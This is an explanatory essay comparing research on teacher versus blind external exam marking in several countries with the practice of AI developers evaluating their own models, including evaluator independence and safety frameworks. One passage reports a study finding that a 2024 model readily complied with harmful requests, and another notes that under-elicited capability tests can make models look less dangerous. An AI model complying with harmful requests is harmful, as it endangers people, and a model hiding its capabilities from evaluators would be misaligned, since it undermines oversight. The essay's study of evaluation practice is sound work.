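# Blind and internal grading in schools, and what the evidence implies for independent AI evaluation

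## Internal marking, external marking and AI evaluations

Teachers often set and mark their own pupils' tests and report the results, which in many countries count towards a leaving certificate or a university place. An internal mark comes from the pupil's own teacher or school, and an external mark comes from someone outside the school who has no tie to the pupil. Several countries have collected both kinds of mark for the same pupils, sometimes for the same scripts, so researchers can compare the two.

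The way AI companies evaluate their models resembles internal marking. They train a model, choose the tests, score the answers and publish the results. Critics say the companies "grade their own homework" and want outsiders to take over some or all of the evaluation. How far the evidence from schools supports the critics depends on who did which tasks in each case.

### From exam paper to grade

Testing involves setting the questions, supervising the test, marking it, sometimes marking it again, and reporting the grade. In an external system, most of the people doing these jobs work for an exam board. In England, senior examiners and subject specialists write the questions and the mark scheme about 18 months ahead, according to *Setting questions*, a guide from JCQ, the council that represents the boards. The papers then go to the schools, where an exams officer keeps them in secure storage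 until the day of the exam. Schools still have a role in supervision, because pupils mostly sit the paper in their own school hall, with supervisors whom the school has found.

AQA, one of the boards, marks more than seven million scripts over around 12 weeks each summer. Examiners first attend a meeting on how to apply the mark scheme. Senior examiners then check samples of their work, and anyone who marks wrongly has to stop and hand over the scripts. Senior staff decide how many marks earn each grade only after all the marks are in. The examiners do not know which school a script comes from, and Ofqual, England's exams regulator, lists the belief that they do as a myth in a lesson plan for pupils. Schools Week, a trade newspaper, reports that examiners also tend to mark single questions instead of whole papers. That weakens the halo effect, in which a good answer to question one makes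 a marker kinder to question two.

An internal system leaves most of this to the teacher, whose influence starts well before the marking. In an example from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares school systems, a school may assess knife skills on a cookery course in an ordinary lesson, at an event for parents or on a work placement. Teachers may also decide whether pupils can use the internet or AI. Ofqual's *A focus on teacher assessment reliability in GCSE and GCE* (2013), a review of the exams that British pupils take at about 16 and 18, raises the further problem that teachers know the task in advance, prepare their pupils for it and care how the pupils do. The reviewers could not estimate the size of these effects because they found no empirical work on them for those exams.

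Most school systems combine internal and external assessment. The OECD counts a paper of unseen questions as an external exam if outsiders set it, mark it, or both, so a teacher may mark an external exam that a national agency wrote. Many countries also moderate schools' marks, by having outsiders check them or by adjusting them statistically. Murchan, Shaw and Likhovtseva (2025) compared 13 systems that moderate school-based assessment and found that they mixed models considerably. In the British version that Ofqual reviewed, a moderator looks at a small sample of each school's work and then accepts the school's marks, adjusts them, or replaces them. It is unclear how well this works, as the reviewers found only one study, from 1992. In that study, up to 40% of history candidates and 10% of psychology candidates would have received a different grade if the moderator's own mark had replaced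 the adjusted one.

### The standard deviation as a unit

The grading gap is the internal mark minus the external mark for the same pupil or script. Whether a gap of three marks is large depends on how widely pupils' marks usually vary, and countries use different scales. Researchers therefore divide the gap by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the marks are. The SD is the square root of the average squared distance between each pupil's mark and the mean. When marks follow a bell curve, about two thirds of pupils score within one SD of the mean.

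Suppose an exam has an average of 60 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15. If a teacher gives a script 63 and an outside examiner gives it 60, the gap is 3/15, or 0.2 SD. A gap of 0.1 SD is 1.5 marks, which moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, past about 40 of every 1,000 candidates. The same 0.1 SD moves a pupil at the 90th percentile only to about the 92nd. A full SD moves the average pupil to the 84th.

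The average gap between teachers' and examiners' marks can mislead. If teachers raise every pupil's mark by 0.1 SD, the average gap shows this leniency. If they raise girls' marks by 0.1 SD and lower boys' marks by the same amount, in a class with equal numbers of each, the average gap is zero even though the marking is unfair. A gap that differs between groups in this way is group bias. If teachers add two marks only to pupils who are two marks short of a pass, which is cut-off manipulation, the average barely moves, but all of those pupils now pass. A gap can also arise without bias, because a teacher who has watched a year's work and an examiner who has read one morning's answers may both be right about different things.

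AI scores are usually reported as percentages of tasks solved and rarely in standard deviations, and there is no cohort of half a million models from which to calculate one. The evidence from schools is therefore a better guide to the direction and causes of bias in AI testing than to its size.

### How developers test an AI model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as answering science questions or fixing faults in a program, with a rule for scoring them. Software marks the tasks that have a right answer. For an essay or a piece of medical advice, people grade the answers, or a second AI model grades them against written criteria. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier tests treated the model as a chatbot that answers a question. Newer tests have it work as an agent, using tools to complete a longer task.

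Whoever runs the test makes choices that affect the score, including the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts, and the tools and computing time allowed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns that models can be surprisingly sensitive to small changes of wording that the first team never tried. The model may also have seen the questions during training, like a pupil who has seen the exam paper in advance.

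A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs useful tasks, and a high score helps sales. A safety evaluation tests whether the model could cause serious harm or behaves against its developer's intentions, and an alarming result can delay a release. Some safety evaluations look for dangerous abilities before the developer has added safeguards, and others test whether the safeguards hold. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue that companies should report both kinds, and find that most reported only one. In their tests, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had high dangerous capabilities and also complied readily with harmful requests, so either result alone would have understated the problem.

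A company's safety framework determines what happens after a worrying result. This policy sets thresholds of dangerous capability, which might include substantial help with building a biological weapon. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an internal team usually tests whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer's role is like that of a school that writes an exam, marks it, and chooses the pass mark.

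The results then appear in a system card, the report that accompanies a model's release. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, showed that a model was safe. He also thought the companies failed to draw out their models' full abilities, which made the models look less dangerous than they were. A lenient teacher gives marks that are too high, but this error makes scores too low, because a low score is the favourable result in a test for dangerous abilities.

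The division of labour looks like this in its plainest form:

| Step | Internal school assessment | External exam | Developer-run AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the test | The teacher, often within national rules | The exam board | The developer, which picks public benchmarks and writes tests of its own |
| Supervising it | The teacher | The school, under the board's rules | The developer, which picks the model version, instructions and tools |
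| Marking | The teacher | Examiners who do not know the school | Software, people or an AI grader of the developer's choosing |
| Re-marking | A colleague or an outside moderator | Senior examiners | An outside assessor, if the developer invites one |
| Reporting | The school | The exam board | The developer |

Anyone can run a benchmark on an AI model that is on sale, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that as of December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. Those with more access worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Some developers have since become more open to outside evaluation. State laws have so far done less to change who does the evaluating. California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework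 and follow it, but, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, they let the companies decide what the framework contains and check their own compliance.

### Five meanings of independence

People call an evaluator independent when they mean at least five different things, and an evaluator can satisfy one and fail the others.

In blind marking, the marker does not know whose work it is. This does not require an outsider, because a teacher can mark numbered scripts from another class in the same school as well as from another school. Similarly, graders can compare two AI answers without learning which model wrote which. A review of a company's safety case can hardly be blind, because the reviewers have to study that company's safeguards and records.

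Independence also means having no stake in the result. A teacher may like a pupil, or work for a school that loses money when results fall. Outsiders have stakes too. Transluce, a non-profit AI evaluator, reports in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by OpenAI employees and 32% from donations by Anthropic employees. It took nothing directly from the developers, had done no paid evaluations, and gives funders no editorial control. Jobs can matter as much as donations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the employment question in AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, covers only people who work for the developer or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation. In one assessment of Anthropic by the evaluator METR, the answer to this question was "No" even though an evaluator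 was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman took the case from METR's own published disclosures, so readers could still learn of the talks.

Control of the test is a separate matter. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outsiders who check the developer's own tests from outsiders who bring their own methods. Those who check the developer's tests may catch a scoring error without asking whether the developer chose an easy test. The Forum also describes outsiders who only supply expertise or extra labor, which may add much knowledge without making the evaluation more independent.

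School marking and AI evaluation also differ in who has the final say. A British moderator can overrule a school's marks, but an outside AI assessor usually cannot overrule a developer. OpenAI, for example, describes outside input as "additional evidence alongside our own assessments" and makes the release decision itself.

Finally, evaluations can differ in who decides whether to publish the result. An exam board issues a bad grade even if the school objects, whereas an AI evaluator may be free to reach any conclusion but still need the developer's permission to publish it.

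*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators whom no AI company owns or governs, no payment that depends on the findings, full editorial control, and redaction only for a limited time and on narrow grounds. It does not ask for blind marking. It also asks that evaluators have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, which is in tension with impartiality. Schools face a similar difficulty, because the teacher knows the pupil best and is also the person most likely to be partial. Brundage and colleagues describe the problem in AI, where companies have inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts but know too little to judge the risk.

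### The homework complaint

Miles Brundage, the lead author of that paper, worked at OpenAI for seven years and then founded AVERI, an institute that argues for outside audits of AI companies. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, summarised AVERI's idea as "AI companies shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework". A commentary in Fortune (2026) supporting a bill to license outside verifiers has since used the same phrase. AVERI does not conduct audits itself, but its funders include an AI insurance company that has a use for such audits.

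In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that nobody relies on a carmaker's own crash tests, yet AI safety claims rest "entirely" on tests by the companies or by vendors the companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, because government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed. The narrower claim that a developer can usually choose which outsiders get access holds up better.

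A developer evaluating its own model is more like a school marking its own pupils' work than a pupil grading her own homework. Like a school, the developer has trained the candidate, knows it well, and gains or loses by its result. Research on teachers' marking is therefore a fairer test of the complaint that developers grade their own homework than its wording implies.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving much of the evaluation work inside AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum maintains that outside assessment can complement internal testing but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. Its members are the companies under test, so the claim should be treated with caution, though their interest doesn't refute it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has no such interest, considers the science too immature for an outside test to certify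 a system as safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

Researchers who study schools also disagree. *The merits of teacher assessment versus external exams to measure student achievement* (2025) reports that economists have gathered much evidence of bias in teachers' marks, while educationalists and psychologists reply that teachers' marks and exam results generally agree closely and that the stress of high-stakes exams harms pupils. Teachers' marks could be biased and still agree closely with exam results if teachers mostly rank pupils correctly but mark some too high or too low. For AI, the question is whether marking by insiders introduces enough bias to matter and, if so, which of the five kinds of independence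 removes it.

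## Israel, Finland and Denmark: work marked with and without the pupil's name

Researchers test whether teachers mark some pupils more harshly than others by comparing the gap between teacher and external marks for two groups, such as boys and girls. The external marks are usually blind as well.

### The two-mark method

The calculation subtracts one group's grading gap from another's:

group bias = (internal − external mark for group A) − (internal − external mark for group B)

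Suppose boys average 70 from their own teachers and 72 from outside examiners, while girls average 76 and 74. The gap between teachers' and examiners' marks is −2 for boys and +2 for girls. Subtracting the girls' gap from the boys' gives −4, a bias of four points against boys. If the standard deviation is 20, that is 0.20 SD, enough to move a boy from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

Economists call this a difference-in-differences, and its main advantage is how much it cancels out. If teachers gave every pupil five extra points, both gaps would rise by five and the result would still be −4. The girls in the example also get higher marks than the boys from the outside markers, but that lead is present in both sets of marks and cancels too, so the groups don't have to be equally able. The calculation doesn't show whether teachers took four points from each boy, gave four to each girl,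 or did a bit of both.

The formula also measures bias only if nothing except the marker makes the gap between the two marks larger for one group than for the other. Both marks must be for the same skill. If the school mark includes homework, and girls do more homework, the formula will show a bias against boys even if every teacher marks fairly. If pupils sit two separate exams, neither group can be more affected by nerves in one of them or revise more in between. If boys started revising after the school exam and gained four points by the external one, the result would be the same as in the example. The outside marker must also be fair, or at least unable to tell the groups apart.

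Most of these worries don't apply when both markers read the same script, because the pupil sat one exam on one day. When there are two exams, the researcher has to rule out each worry separately.

### Two exams in Israel

Israeli pupils need a matriculation certificate to get into university. Lavy (2008), in *Do gender stereotypes reduce girls' or boys' human capital outcomes?*, studied pupils who finished school between 2000 and 2002, when the final mark in a subject was the mean of a school exam and a state exam. The school exam had the same format and question bank as the state exam. Pupils sat both at their own school, with the state exam usually one to three weeks after the school exam. Their teacher marked the school exam knowing whose it was, while two outside examiners marked the state exam and saw only an identity number. The ministry penalised schools whose marks strayed too far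 from the state's, which gave teachers a reason to stay close.

Lavy found a bias against boys in all nine subjects he examined, although earlier research had led him to expect a bias against girls, especially in maths and science. The bias was typically about 0.10 SD, ranging from 0.05 in literature to 0.18 in English, and reached about 0.25 in single exams. In English, boys scored 0.11 SD higher than girls in the state exam, but girls scored higher in the teachers' marks. The maths estimate is based on about 55,000 pairs of marks, but the chemistry estimate is based on fewer than 5,000, too few to rule out zero bias at the usual 5% significance level.

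Lavy converted the marks to standard units, separately for each exam, before comparing them, and this affects the results. The table shows his estimates beside the gaps in ordinary marks out of 100, calculated from his averages for girls and boys. Negative figures mean a bias against boys.

| Subject | Girls: school minus state mark | Boys: school minus state mark | Bias in points | Lavy's estimate in SD |
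|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.2 | 4.7 | −2.5 | −0.18 |
| Physics | 5.9 | 4.0 | −1.9 | −0.13 |
| Biology | 4.0 | 1.9 | −2.1 | −0.13 |
| Computer science | 12.3 | 10.0 | −2.3 | −0.12 |
| Maths | 2.6 | 1.8 | −0.8 | −0.09 |
| Bible studies | 10.9 | 11.1 | +0.2 | −0.08 |
| History | 8.7 | 8.0 | −0.7 | −0.08 |
| Chemistry | 7.6 | 7.4 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Literature | 6.3 | 6.2 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

In Bible studies, girls led boys by 5.4 points in the state exam and 5.2 in the school exam, so boys lost no points under school marking. But teachers' marks were less spread out than the examiners', with a standard deviation of about 15 instead of 21, so a five-point lead put girls further ahead of boys in the ranking. Lavy got very similar results using pupils' percentile ranks, so boys did lose rank. Points matter more for a university place, though, because the final mark is a plain average of the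 two exams. The bias is around two points in four subjects and under one point in the other five, and averaging in the state exam halves it.

Lavy spends most of the paper trying to explain the bias without blaming the teachers. One obvious explanation is that boys may revise late, after the school exam but before the state exam. About a quarter of the pupils took a second state exam in English at the end of August, three or four months after the school exam, and with those marks the bias was 0.145 SD instead of 0.180. Lavy concludes that timing is not the cause. The test does show that the bias also appears when the exams are months apart, but a boy who had not revised by May could have caught up by August just as he could by June. Since the school exam always comes first, late revision is hard to rule out with these data.

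If the state exam made girls more anxious than boys, that would have the same effect. Lavy replies that the two exams count equally, which is a fair point. He also replies that girls outscore boys on the state exam in almost every subject, but this is a weaker point because anxious pupils can still score higher.

Teachers might also be marking down boys who disrupt lessons or stay away. Lavy had no records of behaviour, so he used the marks that pupils' other teachers had given them in earlier years, reasoning that a boy who behaves badly with one teacher has probably done so with several. When he allowed for these marks, the bias in Bible studies hardly changed and the bias in English fell only from 0.18 to 0.15 SD, but the bias in biology fell by about two thirds, from 0.12 to 0.04. Lavy thinks the results as a whole count against the behaviour explanation, but the fall in biology means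 that either the pupils had done something their other teachers also noticed, or those teachers shared the bias.

He had better evidence against the idea that teachers mark by expectation, giving girls the benefit of the doubt because girls usually do better. Economists call this statistical discrimination. If it were the cause, marking should have favoured boys in schools where boys had outscored girls in earlier exams. But in those schools the bias against boys in maths was 0.12 SD, slightly larger than in other schools.

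Two further tests suggest that the teachers cause the bias, though neither is strong evidence. Advanced pupils could replace an exam with a thesis, which they discussed with the outside examiner in person, so both markers knew who had written it. The bias for theses was close to zero, as one would expect if knowing the pupil causes it. But there were only about 1,100 such pupils, and the margin of error is wide enough to include the bias found in each of the nine subjects. Lavy also found that the bias varied with the teacher. In maths it was 0.19 SD among male teachers and 0.04 among female ones, while in physics women's bias was about twice men's. Pupils have no obvious reason to revise differently according to their teacher's sex, so he concludes that the teachers are responsible. But each comparison rests on a few dozen schools, and the pattern changes from subject to subject, as it would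 if much of the variation were due to chance.

Lavy's evidence makes some bias likely, but he concedes that he cannot tell whether teachers were lenient towards girls or tough on boys. He adds that a teacher might be tough on boys because she expects more of them.

### One script and two markers in Finland

In Finland, two people mark the same answers to the school-leaving exam. A teacher at the pupil's school marks them first and sees the pupil's name. The national exam board then sends the answers to a randomly chosen outside examiner, who doesn't see the name and gives the mark that counts. The teacher's mark only gives pupils an early idea of how they did. In *The extent and consequences of teacher biases against immigrants*, Sahlström and Silliman (2024) compared the two marks for about 550,000 exams by 110,000 pupils.

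Relative to other pupils, those with an immigrant background (all known parents born abroad) got marks 0.06 SD lower from teachers than from the outside examiners. The gap was 0.34 SD among pupils who ended up with the top grade, 0.14 SD in the next grade down, and close to zero in the lower grades. It was 0.57 SD in foreign languages other than English and 0.12 SD in literature, but within about 0.02 SD of zero in maths, English, the sciences and the remaining subjects. Sahlström and Silliman point out that teachers have the most discretion in subjects like languages and literature, where pupils write long answers, and much less in maths.

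The 0.06 figure describes the bias immigrant pupils face across all their exams. It overstates how differently a typical teacher treats two pupils in the same class, because immigrant pupils more often take the foreign-language exams, where teachers and examiners disagree most. The bias fell to 0.02 SD when Sahlström and Silliman compared only pupils with the same teacher, and to 0.01 SD when they compared pupils within the same subject.

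Part of the language result may have an innocent explanation. A small school may have no specialist in a language, so a less expert colleague marks the exam. A pupil who grew up speaking Russian could write better Russian than that teacher can recognise. Such mistakes would mainly affect the best immigrant pupils, and would fit the finding that pupils from Russian and eastern European families lost the most. Sahlström and Silliman lean towards a less innocent explanation, such as discomfort at seeing minority pupils reach the top. They doubt that teachers simply mark by group averages, because boys do worse than girls on average and teachers hardly marked boys down at all.

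Most Finnish teachers showed little sign of bias, and the median teacher's bias was practically zero. A minority with a strong bias against immigrants, often in small rural schools, pulled the average down to −0.02 SD. An average over a whole school system can therefore hide a few teachers whose marks are badly wrong, and it is a poor guide to how any one teacher marks.

Two features of the system probably make the estimates too small. The outside examiners cannot see the pupil's name, but they can see the teacher's mark and may stay close to it. Grammar mistakes may also reveal which pupils learned Finnish late, so the examiners could share some of the teachers' bias. However, teachers had little to gain by favouring anyone, since their marks did not decide anything.

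The bias against boys in Finland was 0.005 SD, about a twentieth of the typical value Lavy found in Israel. Finnish teachers may be fairer, or may have had less reason to adjust a mark that did not count. The difference would also arise if part of the Israeli result came from boys doing better on the second day, because in Finland both marks were for the same script.

### Half-hidden names in Denmark

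In both Israel and Finland, the marker who knew the pupil's name also came from the pupil's school. Any bias in these teachers' marking may come from the name, which shows a pupil's sex or background, or from years of teaching the pupil. A badly designed reform in Denmark makes it possible to study the effect of the name separately.

Until 2015, the pupil's teacher and an outside examiner marked the Danish school-leaving essay together, with the pupil's full name on the paper. In 2016 the ministry had the outside examiner mark alone and replaced the name with a code. For convenience, the code was the pupil's existing computer username, made up of the first four letters of the first name and four digits. "joha1234" could be a Johannes or a Johanne, but every examiner knew that "caro2947" was a Caroline, because Danish teachers have the same kind of username. The reform therefore hid the sex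 of some pupils but not others, depending on their first names.

Rangvid (2018), in *Gender Discrimination in Exam Grading?*, used this accident to compare about 27,500 pupils. Relative to girls, boys whose code hid their sex scored 0.047 SD higher on the essay than boys whose code revealed it. In maths, they scored 0.034 SD lower. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, because only about 3% of the pupils had a truly neutral code. For the essay, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.16 SD.

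Some codes suggested the wrong sex. A boy called Marius became "mari", which looks like Maria, and a girl called Patricia became "patr", which looks like Patrick. Boys gained between 0.07 and 0.15 SD relative to girls when their codes were misleading, and the estimate was statistically significant under the two stricter definitions of a misleading code. This is the best evidence of bias in the Danish data, though it is one of many comparisons that Rangvid ran.

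Rangvid also had examiners re-mark 251 of the essays with the codes removed. Boys gained 0.035 SD relative to girls, or 0.08 SD when she excluded essays that still contained a clue to the pupil's identity. With so few essays, the standard error was about 0.10, so these results are weak evidence on whether removing the codes affected boys and girls differently.

The working paper describes these results as imprecise but consistent with a bias against boys. The published version, Rangvid's *Gender Discrimination in Exam Grading?* (2019), concludes that the results are evidence against any systematic gender bias. The working paper's numbers are compatible both with no bias and with one as large as the typical bias in Israel. They also make it unlikely that hiding a pupil's sex from a grader who doesn't know the pupil would close much of the gap between girls and boys in essay writing, which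 was about half a standard deviation.

Other researchers have deliberately put misleading names on pupils' work. The economists Rema Hanna and Leigh Linden published an experiment in India in 2012 in which they randomly labelled pupils' work as coming from a high or a low caste before teachers marked it. Because the labels are random, this design needs none of the assumptions about nerves and revision. Rangvid describes the results of this experiment and two similar ones on immigrant names as mixed. Sahlström and Silliman report that teachers in one of those two, from the Netherlands, showed no bias against immigrants. Such experiments measure how a label affects a marker who does not know the pupil, so a null result does not rule out bias in teachers who have known their pupils for years.

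### Anonymous exams at universities

Universities normally mark their own students' exams, so removing the names makes marking blind without bringing in outside examiners. Stockholm University removed names in 2009. *Biased grades?* (Bygren, 2019) compared grades before and after the change and found no substantial effect on the gap between men and women. Students with foreign names seemed to have done slightly better when examiners could see the names, the opposite of the Finnish result, but this finding depended on the choice of statistical model.

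*The Effect of an Anonymous Grading Reform* (Jansson and Tyrefors, 2025), a later study of the same reform, did find a gender effect. It used almost all the affected grades at the university, whereas the earlier studies had used only some of them. Women's grades rose by about 0.035 SD relative to men's once the exams were anonymous, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The effect came from smaller classes and from departments with mostly male staff.

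At the university, women got slightly lower marks when examiners could see their names, whereas Israeli schoolteachers marked against boys. Jansson and Tyrefors mention that markers may favour their own sex, which could explain the difference because most schoolteachers are women and most university teachers are men. But among the maths teachers in Lavy's study, the men were harder on boys than the women were. The result for small classes suggests another possibility, that anonymity matters most when the examiner knows the student personally.

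British universities adopted anonymous marking partly to narrow the gaps between groups of students. Hinton and Higson (2017), in *A large-scale examination of the effectiveness of anonymous marking*, checked 30,674 archived records to see whether it had. According to Times Higher Education's *Blind marking ‘does little’ to reduce student attainment gaps*, some gaps shrank by between 0.6 and 1.5 per cent after the change, and the gap between white and Asian students in coursework grew by 0.3 per cent. Gaps also narrowed over the same period in oral exams, where the examiner sees the student, so even the small improvements may have had another cause.

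Hinton and Higson call the effect of anonymous marking negligible. Their finding concerns gaps in results, which can persist even under fair marking if one group arrives at university less well prepared. But if biased marking had caused a large part of the gaps, removing the names should have made a visible difference, and it did not.

### What a hidden name leaves in place

Removing a pupil's name does not always hide their group. Scripts in Israel's state exam show only an identity number and a school code, but most religious Jews write an Aramaic abbreviation, meaning "with the help of heaven", at the top of any document. Lavy, Sand and Shayo (2018), in *The Surprisingly Small Effects of Religion-Based Discrimination in Education*, used this habit to test whether religious and secular examiners favour pupils from their own group. They inferred how religious the examiners were from the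 schools their children attended. A computer assigns each script to two examiners at random, so the researchers could use over 3.5 million marks to compare how religious and secular examiners graded similar work.

Examiners gave about 0.01 SD more to pupils who shared their level of religious observance. Men accounted for nearly all of this difference, with a bias of 0.03 SD, while women, who made up 83% of the examiners, showed little or none. The bias was stronger at the top of the scale, where religious men, about 5% of the examiners, were six to ten percentage points more likely to raise a script's mark to a perfect 100 when a religious pupil had written it. The rest of the system diluted their influence. When both examiners shared the pupil's level of observance, the chance of passing rose by half a percentage point.

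Ordinary schoolwork contains other clues to who wrote it. Lavy notes that Hebrew verbs reveal the writer's sex, as handwriting often does, though the bias was no smaller in subjects where pupils write little Hebrew. About one in ten of the Danish essays Rangvid sampled contained the pupil's name, for example in the byline of an invented newspaper article, and girls tended to choose female narrators. She suggests specifying the narrator in the task, for example by asking every pupil to tell the story from Peter's point of view. Markers who can still guess a pupil's group are only partly blind, so studies of this kind probably understate the effect of perfect anonymity.

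Hiding pupils' names also does little to reduce leniency. Israeli teachers gave both girls and boys about 11 points more in Bible studies than the state examiners did. A teacher who marks her own class by number still knows it is her class and can be just as generous to all of it. Outside examiners can be lenient too. In the Danish re-marking experiment, examiners who had also marked in the real exam gave essays marks that were on average 13% lower than the same essays had received in that exam. Rangvid attributes this mainly to the lower stakes, since the second mark didn't affect pupils' futures and they couldn't complain about it. Average marks had not fallen when the ministry introduced the codes, so hiding the names is unlikely to have caused the drop.

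Anonymity also doesn't stop markers from being lenient near a threshold. Lavy and colleagues found far more marks than expected at exactly 55, the pass mark, and at exactly 100, with a shortage just below each. The state examiners who gave those marks had never met the pupils, but seeing that a script was a point short of a pass was enough to make them lenient.

A biased teacher may also do harm outside the exam. In Finland, university admission already depends on the blind examiner's mark and not the teacher's. Yet Sahlström and Silliman found that fewer immigrant pupils went on to higher education from schools whose teachers marked immigrants down, after allowing for the pupils' earlier grades and family background. The link is modest, and it combines marks from one set of pupils with the later careers of an older set. If it is causal, the harm was done before the exam, in lessons and in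 advice about what to study.

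## England: teacher assessment beside tests, and in place of exams

In the early 2000s, pupils in England aged 11 and 14 got one result from their teacher and another from a national test. In 2020 and 2021, the government cancelled the exams that pupils take at 16 and at 18 (A-levels) because of the pandemic, and used teachers' grades instead. Teachers had shown little general leniency in the earlier assessments, but when their grades replaced A-level exams, the share of top grades rose by three quarters in two years.

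### Teachers and tests at age 11

Teachers and the test placed pupils on the same scale, on which level 4 was the expected standard at age 11. Outside markers graded the test, while teachers judged pupils' work over the whole course. *Test scores, subjective assessment and stereotyping of ethnic minorities* (Burgess and Greaves, 2009) compared the two results for about 2.3 million pupils between 2002 and 2005. Burgess and Greaves published a later version as an article under the same title in 2013.

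In English, teachers' assessments matched the test results for 71% of pupils. Teachers placed 15% of pupils one level below their test result and 9% one level above. In maths, the two matched for 76% of pupils, and teachers placed about 10% lower and about 10% higher. In science, they matched for 72%, and teachers placed 20% a level below the test result and 6% a level above. If the test results were accurate, these teachers were slightly harsh overall.

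They were harsher on some ethnic groups than on others. The first two columns of figures below cover pupils who reached level 4 in the English test. The last column covers pupils at all levels and compares each group with white pupils who had the same test result, went to the same school and were similar in sex, family poverty, special needs and home language.

| Ethnic group | Teacher's level below test | Teacher's level above test | Extra chance of under-rating, in percentage points |
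|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12.4% | 10.2% | – |
| Black Caribbean | 17.2% | 7.5% | +2.5 |
| Black African | 18.3% | 7.4% | +1.7 |
| Pakistani | 20.2% | 6.2% | +1.0 |
| Bangladeshi | 18.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Indian | 13.8% | 10.0% | −1.8 |
| Chinese | 13.3% | 10.7% | −1.9 |

The result for Indian pupils depends heavily on which white pupils they are compared with. Across all levels, teachers under-rated Indian pupils 2.1 percentage points more often than white pupils. Among pupils with the same test result, the difference was 1.7 points, and it disappeared once Burgess and Greaves controlled for the other pupil characteristics. Indian pupils were also more often in schools that under-rated everyone, so teachers were 1.8 points less likely to under-rate them than similar white pupils in the same school.

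Such adjustments can also hide a bias. Pakistani pupils were 5.9 points more likely to be under-rated than white pupils with the same test result, but only 1.0 point more likely after all the adjustments. Part of the drop comes from comparing Pakistani pupils with others who speak a second language at home. If teachers underestimate pupils who speak a second language at home, the adjusted figure leaves out some of the harm.

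Burgess and Greaves suggest that teachers rely on stereotypes based on local experience. For example, the results of a school's earlier Black Caribbean pupils would influence how its teachers judge current ones. They tested this using each group's results at the same school in the previous year. Where a group had averaged one level higher in English, teachers were 3.1 percentage points less likely to under-rate its pupils a year later. The link was weaker in science and weakest in maths.

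The test supports the model, but last year's results explain little of the gap between groups. In the smaller sample with those results, controlling for them reduced the extra risk for Black Caribbean pupils only from 3.3 to 2.9 points. The pattern could also arise without stereotyping, because test results are partly luck. A pupil who scores a level 5 is more likely to have been lucky if her group usually scores 4 at her school. A teacher who judged every pupil correctly would therefore place such pupils below their test results more often than pupils from a group that usually scores 5.

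Bad behaviour is a less convincing explanation, because a reputation for misbehaving should lower a pupil's marks in every subject, and the ethnic gaps differed between subjects even for the same pupil. In a separate survey of 13- and 14-year-olds, Pakistani and Bangladeshi pupils were less likely than white pupils to be in trouble in most of their classes, and more likely to do their homework.

### The results at 14 and the wider evidence

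Gibbons and Chevalier (2007), in *Assessment, Achievement and Participation*, studied about 1.4 million 14-year-olds and doubted that stereotyping explained the differences between teacher assessments and test scores. Teachers favoured boys in English, where boys did worse than girls, and favoured girls in maths and science, where boys had a slight lead in overall results. Stereotyping would have the opposite effect, because teachers would overrate pupils from groups that usually do well. In English, ethnic minority pupils got lower marks from teachers than from tests, but the group differences were only about 0.04 standard deviations.

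Pupils' overall attainment mattered more. Teachers overrated weak pupils and underrated strong ones, apparently because they avoided extreme marks. Luck in the tests could produce the same pattern, so Gibbons and Chevalier also sorted pupils by their results at age 11, which came from different tests and teachers, and found that the pattern weakened but remained.

They also checked whether a pupil whose teacher underrated her in one subject was underrated in other subjects or at another age. At 14, when pupils usually have a different teacher for each subject, the correlation between any two subjects' grading gaps was at most 0.08. At 11, when one teacher usually covers all three subjects, it reached 0.17. The correlation between pupils' gaps at 11 and their gaps at 14 was at most 0.02. This suggests that the gaps depend more on how a particular teacher sees a particular pupil than on the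 pupil's sex or ethnicity, which stay the same across subjects and ages.

When Ofqual was preparing for teachers' grades to replace exams a second time, it reviewed 22 studies from England and abroad in *Systematic divergence between teacher and test-based assessment* (Lee and Newton, 2021). Its researchers found little sign that teachers generally overrated pupils in England's national assessments. Teachers' assessments matched test results for more than 60% of pupils in every subject at ages 11 and 14 except English at 14, where 53% matched and the differences went almost equally in both directions.

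But the teachers could usually see the test results before deciding their own assessments, which probably increased agreement. Dutch teachers, who could also see the results, agreed with the tests on about 81% of pupils. Norwegian teachers, who could not, agreed with the exam on about 60%, though on a different grading scale. In both countries, teachers who disagreed with the test were much more likely to be generous than harsh. Seeing the results may therefore be only part of the reason English teachers were not lenient. English teachers also had less to gain from generosity than teachers who award a leaving certificate, because their assessments did not lead to a qualification.

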